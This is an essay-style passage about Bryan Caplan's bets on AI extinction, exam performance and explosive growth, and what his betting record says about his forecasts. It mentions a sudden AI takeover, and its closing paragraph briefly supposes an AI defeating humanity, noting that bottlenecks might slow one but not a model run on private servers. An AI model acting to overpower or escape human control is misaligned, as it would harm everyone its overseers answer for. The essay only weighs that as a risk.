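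Tyler Cowen proposed a cheaper test in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against the market would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay off when prices fall below a set level, while keeping other investments. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe when the owner could cash in. Few people who worry about AI do this, so he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad.

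Cowen's test works for people who expect a slow and visible disaster. Someone who expects a sudden takeover, as Yudkowsky does, can refuse to buy the options without contradicting that belief, because they might never pay out.

Interest rates contain some information about what investors expect, but little about the risk of extinction. Chow and his co-authors built a model in which transformative AI either raises economic growth to 30% a year or kills everyone. Without such AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%. With a set of timelines based on Cotra's, it predicts a 30-year rate of 5.9%, whereas the actual American rate was 1.6%. Yet changing the chance that the AI is nonaligned from zero to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because people have less reason to save whether they expect to die or to become rich. An AI boom that harmed nobody could therefore raise rates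 and make Caplan regret his bet even though he was right about extinction. But with only three years left, the rise would have to be enormous to lift the 13-year average above 5.5%.

Critics question even the link between interest rates and timelines. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors who expect AGI soon cannot get rich by betting on it, because by the time they are proved right they will be dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. They would just spend more, and no individual can spend enough to move the market. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* contains the sensible middle position that low rates cannot give a date for AGI but are evidence that most investors do not expect it soon.

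### The bets with Greg Colbourn

Nobody else took Caplan's bet for nine years. In 2026, he paid $250 to a man he calls Greg Colburn, almost certainly the Greg Colbourn who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum. Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

The new bet copies the terms of 2017, but Caplan now doubles his money in less than four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. If he would otherwise have spent the money and discounts later spending at 2%, his break-even probability of doom is about 46%, compared with 35% for the first bet. If he would have saved it, he gains unless his other investments return more than 19%, so his acceptance reveals even less about his view of doom than it did in 2017. Caplan noted that the pessimists should also prefer the new bet, given the pace of AI since 2017.

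Colbourn had already made a larger bet of the same type with Vasco Grilo, who describes it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice (currently an animal charity) in January 2028. The implied real return is about 21% a year.

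Grilo's reasoning confirms that the optimist's beliefs about doom matter little. He put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million, but he based his decision on the risk of default. Global stocks growing at 5% a year would have multiplied his money by 1.2 over the same period, while the bet promised to double it. To match that return, he needed to expect only 60% of the promised payment, and he expected about 90%.

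The high price is more informative about Colbourn, who put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90% and expected AGI within five years. He thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, which is close to the break-even probability. His bets are therefore consistent with his stated beliefs, but he also had other motives. He wanted to show he was serious, and he believed money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He also expected his risky investments to more than double in value if the world survived.

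Commenters told Colbourn he had made a bad deal. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that he could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI himself and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise. He is a partial exception to Caplan's claim about doomers and debt. He was willing to borrow at high rates, but to fund a campaign rather than to enjoy his final years.

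Larger bets faced the trust problem that Jones had identified in 2012. Colbourn was willing to stake up to $250,000 and considered using his house as security, but he had heard that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. He also thought a bet would send a stronger signal if his opponent did not worry about AI at all. Caplan is that kind of opponent, but a $250 stake is too small to test how confident either of them is.

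## Does his betting record make his view of AI more credible?

One small bet proves little, so Caplan asks people to judge him on the whole series. In April 2023 he told The Guardian that he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due. A few weeks earlier, Matthew Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* had put the streak at 24. Caplan had still not lost in March 2024, when Metaculus opened *The Bryan Caplan Collection*, a set of forecasting questions about his unsettled bets. No newer total has turned up. Metaculus quotes his prediction from 2020: "Will I lose eventually? Almost surely, because I'm going to keep betting."

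Caplan thinks his winning streak shows good judgement. After his 21st win, he wrote on Econlib that a consistent run of wins "is almost all signal", with little luck in it. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with him about AI risk, had defended him on this point three years earlier. When other commenters on Econlib (2017) criticised Caplan's record, then 14 wins, Yudkowsky told them not to be too clever to see the obvious: "Bryan wins a lot of bets. It means something important."

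### Betting against drama

In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan credits his wins to two habits. He starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction. Before betting Tyler Cowen about US unemployment, for example, he looked at the figures back to 1948 and assumed the future would resemble them. He also listens for exaggeration and offers to bet against it, which he described to The Guardian as "betting against drama".

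Betting against exaggerated claims makes it easier to build a winning streak, but the streak is then harder to interpret. The first bet listed in Caplan's (2016) inventory is his $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president. At those odds, he had to be more than 99.5% sure to expect a profit. He was surely right, but winning such a bet does not show unusual foresight. A commenter in 2017 compared him to a baseball player who swings only at easy pitches, and suggested counting the money he won instead of the number of wins. A reader of Caplan's blog later asked whether he would consider a bet he thought was only 80/20.

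*Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog, raises two more doubts. The public hears about only some bets, and people often bet to make a point or for fun, so there may be little "smart money" on the other side. Caplan's record is therefore good evidence that people who make wild claims are usually wrong. It counts against someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a 5% and a 0.01% chance of doom.

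A perfect record can also depend on small accidents. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large member would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but took so long to do it that Caplan won by 30 days. His readers still argue about whether he won on a technicality. The underlying dispute was about whether the EU was falling apart, and he was right that it wasn't. An earlier Brexit would have ended his perfect record, but his judgement would have been no worse.

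The count leaves out unsettled bets that he is losing. In 2014 he bet that average global temperatures in 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above those of 2000–2014. According to Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), written by his opponent, 2026–2029 would have to be more than 1.2°C colder than 2015–2025 for Caplan to win. He risked $333.33 to win $1,000, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and losing would not by itself show that the bet was a bad one.

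This bet is nevertheless more like the AI dispute than most of his wins. Climate scientists used a theory of what causes warming to predict that temperatures would rise. Caplan bet that they would stay flat, and the scientists were right. The comparison has limits, because scientists had tested their climate models against far more data than anyone has about superhuman AI.

### What 23 wins can show

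If all 23 bets had been coin flips, the chance of winning them all would have been about 1 in 8.4 million, so luck alone does not explain the record. Either skill or easy opponents could explain it.

Suppose he has the same probability q of losing each bet. His chance of winning 23 in a row is then (1 − q)^23, which falls to 5% when q is about 12%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any loss rate up to about 12%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of 1 in 25, or 4%, for his chance of losing the next bet. Counting 24 wins barely changes either figure. If he loses both his climate bet and the AI bet described below, a record of 23 wins and two losses would raise Laplace's estimate to 11%. That estimate would be a little harsh, since it ignores the open bets he will probably win.

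Caplan would need 299 straight wins to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on his chance of losing a bet below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. At his pace between 2007 and 2023, 299 bets would take about two centuries. Neither his record nor anyone else's can support a very small probability of doom by itself, so an estimate below 1% has to rest on his arguments about AI.

The calculation also treats all bets as alike. We have decades of data on unemployment and elections, and future results usually resemble past ones. A new technology has no such history, so someone who is good at forecasting unemployment and elections may be bad at forecasting its effects. Caplan has also tested his forecasting on AI, with poor results.

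### The exam bet

In January 2023 many of Caplan's friends were excited about ChatGPT. His fellow economist Alex Tabarrok assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics course, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He wrote that this was even worse than he had expected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Caplan was like someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it won only three games out of ten.

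Barnett, who was then studying AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, challenged him to a bet. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of them. Otherwise, Caplan wins $500. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks the grading is unfair.

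Caplan justified the bet with his claim that at least 95% of new technologies are grossly overhyped. A reader of his announcement pointed out that somebody who always predicts "no" will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore. This method works well for winning even-money bets but poorly for judging the risk of extinction, where only the rare exception matters.

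OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later, and a reader named Collin Gray gave it the same exam. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class and was well above the 60 needed for an A. It still made elementary mistakes. For example, it got 3 out of 10 for answering that mechanics' wages would not necessarily rise if licensing reduced their number. Barnett ran the test separately and graded the answers himself, giving it 66, also an A.

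Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post, which contained the answers. Friends told him it hadn't, but he checked by giving it the midterm from a new course. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

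Several readers complained that the new exam mostly tested whether students could repeat Caplan's opinions. For example, GPT-4 lost marks for not saying that the real point of a universal basic income experiment is to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. The complaint is fair, and high marks on such an exam do not prove that an AI can do an economist's job. But the bet was about exams, and his students had taken the same one.

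Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C in 2023 and a B three years later, and thought an A and a B equally likely by 2029. By his own forecast, the bet was favourable but not safe. If the results of the six exams were independent, an AI with a 50% chance of an A on each would have had an 11% chance of getting at least five A's. An AI that can get an A on one exam can probably do so on others, so the chance implied by his forecast was somewhere between 11% and 50%. His big mistake was about speed, since a result he had given a 50% chance of happening within six years happened within three months.

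Caplan refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He also noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe. By July 2023 he was writing that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". In early 2025 a market on the forecasting site Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning, according to the related questions listed on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

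He does not appear to have conceded or settled the bet since then, but he would almost certainly lose if Barnett called for the exams today. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, described a test of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Other sceptics have had the same experience. The mathematician Daniel Litt set out in March 2025 to counter exaggerated predictions about AI, but by August 2026 he had conceded a bet on whether it could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* recounts.

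### Should he now be more worried about extinction?

A reader commenting on the second exam post asked Caplan whether the result would change his mind about AI safety. The reader wondered whether Caplan would worry that safety research might be five years behind if AI's abilities were five years ahead of his expectations. Caplan has never said that GPT-4 raised his estimate of extinction risk, and his view of the danger had not changed by late 2023.

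GPT-4 should have raised Caplan's estimate of AI existential risk at least a little. The chance that AI wipes out humanity by a given date is the chance that it becomes powerful enough by then, multiplied by the chance that it wipes out humanity if it can. Suppose, for illustration, that he had put these at 5% and 2%, for a total risk of 0.1%. If GPT-4 persuaded him to raise the 5% to 25%, the risk would rise fivefold to 0.5%, which he could still call very low.

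He could avoid raising his risk estimate only by becoming more confident that powerful AI will be harmless. GPT-4 answered an economics exam when prompted, which is some evidence that people can direct such systems. But it is weak evidence about systems that could defeat humanity, because GPT-4 could not have defeated humanity whatever its goals were.

The failed forecast also weakens one of Caplan's reasons for optimism. He called GPT-4 "the exception that proves the rule", and a single exception is consistent with a rule that holds 95% of the time. But once he accepts that AI is the exception, he can no longer use the rule to dismiss further claims about AI. GPT-4 does not refute his separate argument from the base rate for predictions of the end of the world.

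### Slow technologies and fast growth

Caplan's fallback position is that even a marvellous technology takes decades to change the economy. He told The Guardian that telephones appeared in the 1870s, but it took about 80 years before people could reliably call Europe, and that electricity and the internet also spread slowly. He said GPT-4 had convinced him that AI's economic effects would be larger and come sooner than he had thought, but because he had expected very little, they could be ten times as large and still not be huge.

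Self-driving cars are a good test of this pattern. In a 2016 remark attributed to him, Caplan doubted that they would arrive within ten years. He was wrong if he meant that the cars would not work by 2026, but right if he meant that they would not replace human drivers. *Self driving car bets* describes a series of even-money bets, starting in early 2016, that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten American cities by July 2023. The optimist lost them, and the first city that might have qualified was Phoenix in 2022. But in *How I Was Wrong About Driverless Cars*, John Palmer admits that he bet a friend a dinner that the technology would fail, then saw cars with nobody at the wheel coping well with the streets of San Francisco.

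In July 2023, while losing the exam bet, Caplan made another bet with Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Caplan agreed to pay if gross world product, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year, exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same threshold for "explosive" growth. Caplan would owe $2,000 worth of shares in the S&P 500 at July 2023 prices, and Barnett would owe $500 worth. These odds favour Caplan if he thinks the chance of such a year is below 20%. In Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product* (2024), 43 forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning, so by their estimate he has only a slight edge.

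Barnett, like Karnofsky, relies on how quickly companies could copy AI workers. Caplan replied that the real world is full of bottlenecks, especially political ones, and asked how output could "more than double" in a year when building permits take a decade. The bet requires a rise of only 30%, but his point about permits still applies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left open how much regulation and physical bottlenecks would slow growth. Caplan had therefore chosen some of the better objections. One of his readers answered that countries that hold AI back could lose out to those that don't.

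Base rates do not settle this dispute either. Davidson notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which favours Caplan. But growth in world output has sped up enormously over 10,000 years, which favours Barnett.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted a bet that covered disasters as well as booms. Under the terms in Caplan's post *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan pays $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Caplan breaks even on average if the combined chance of the two outcomes is one in six, or about 17%. Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, and growth of 3% a year would not double it. Caplan is the judge, and he has promised to count unusual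 production, such as anything autonomous AIs build in space. One reader of the post gave Karnofsky about a 10% chance of winning, much of it from the possibility of a war that might have nothing to do with AI.

By late 2026, AI could solve research problems in physics, but annual world economic growth had not come close to 30%. This is what Caplan's argument about slow adoption predicts. It is still early, because Barnett and Karnofsky allowed about 20 years for such growth and fewer than four have passed since GPT-4's release.

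People who study the question also take rapid growth more seriously than Caplan does. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports a bet made that August on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. The 4-to-1 odds match those in Caplan's bet with Barnett, but the deadline is nine years earlier. The post's author sides with Moll.

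Even if Caplan wins both growth bets, he will not have shown that extinction was unlikely. The bottlenecks he describes offer some protection, because slow permits and scarce materials would hamper an AI that needed factories or robots to defeat humanity. But a company does not need a permit to run its most capable model on its own servers, and AI developers adopted AI for their own research long before most of the economy did. The two bets also could not pay out if humanity went extinct, because the stakes lapse if either party dies.
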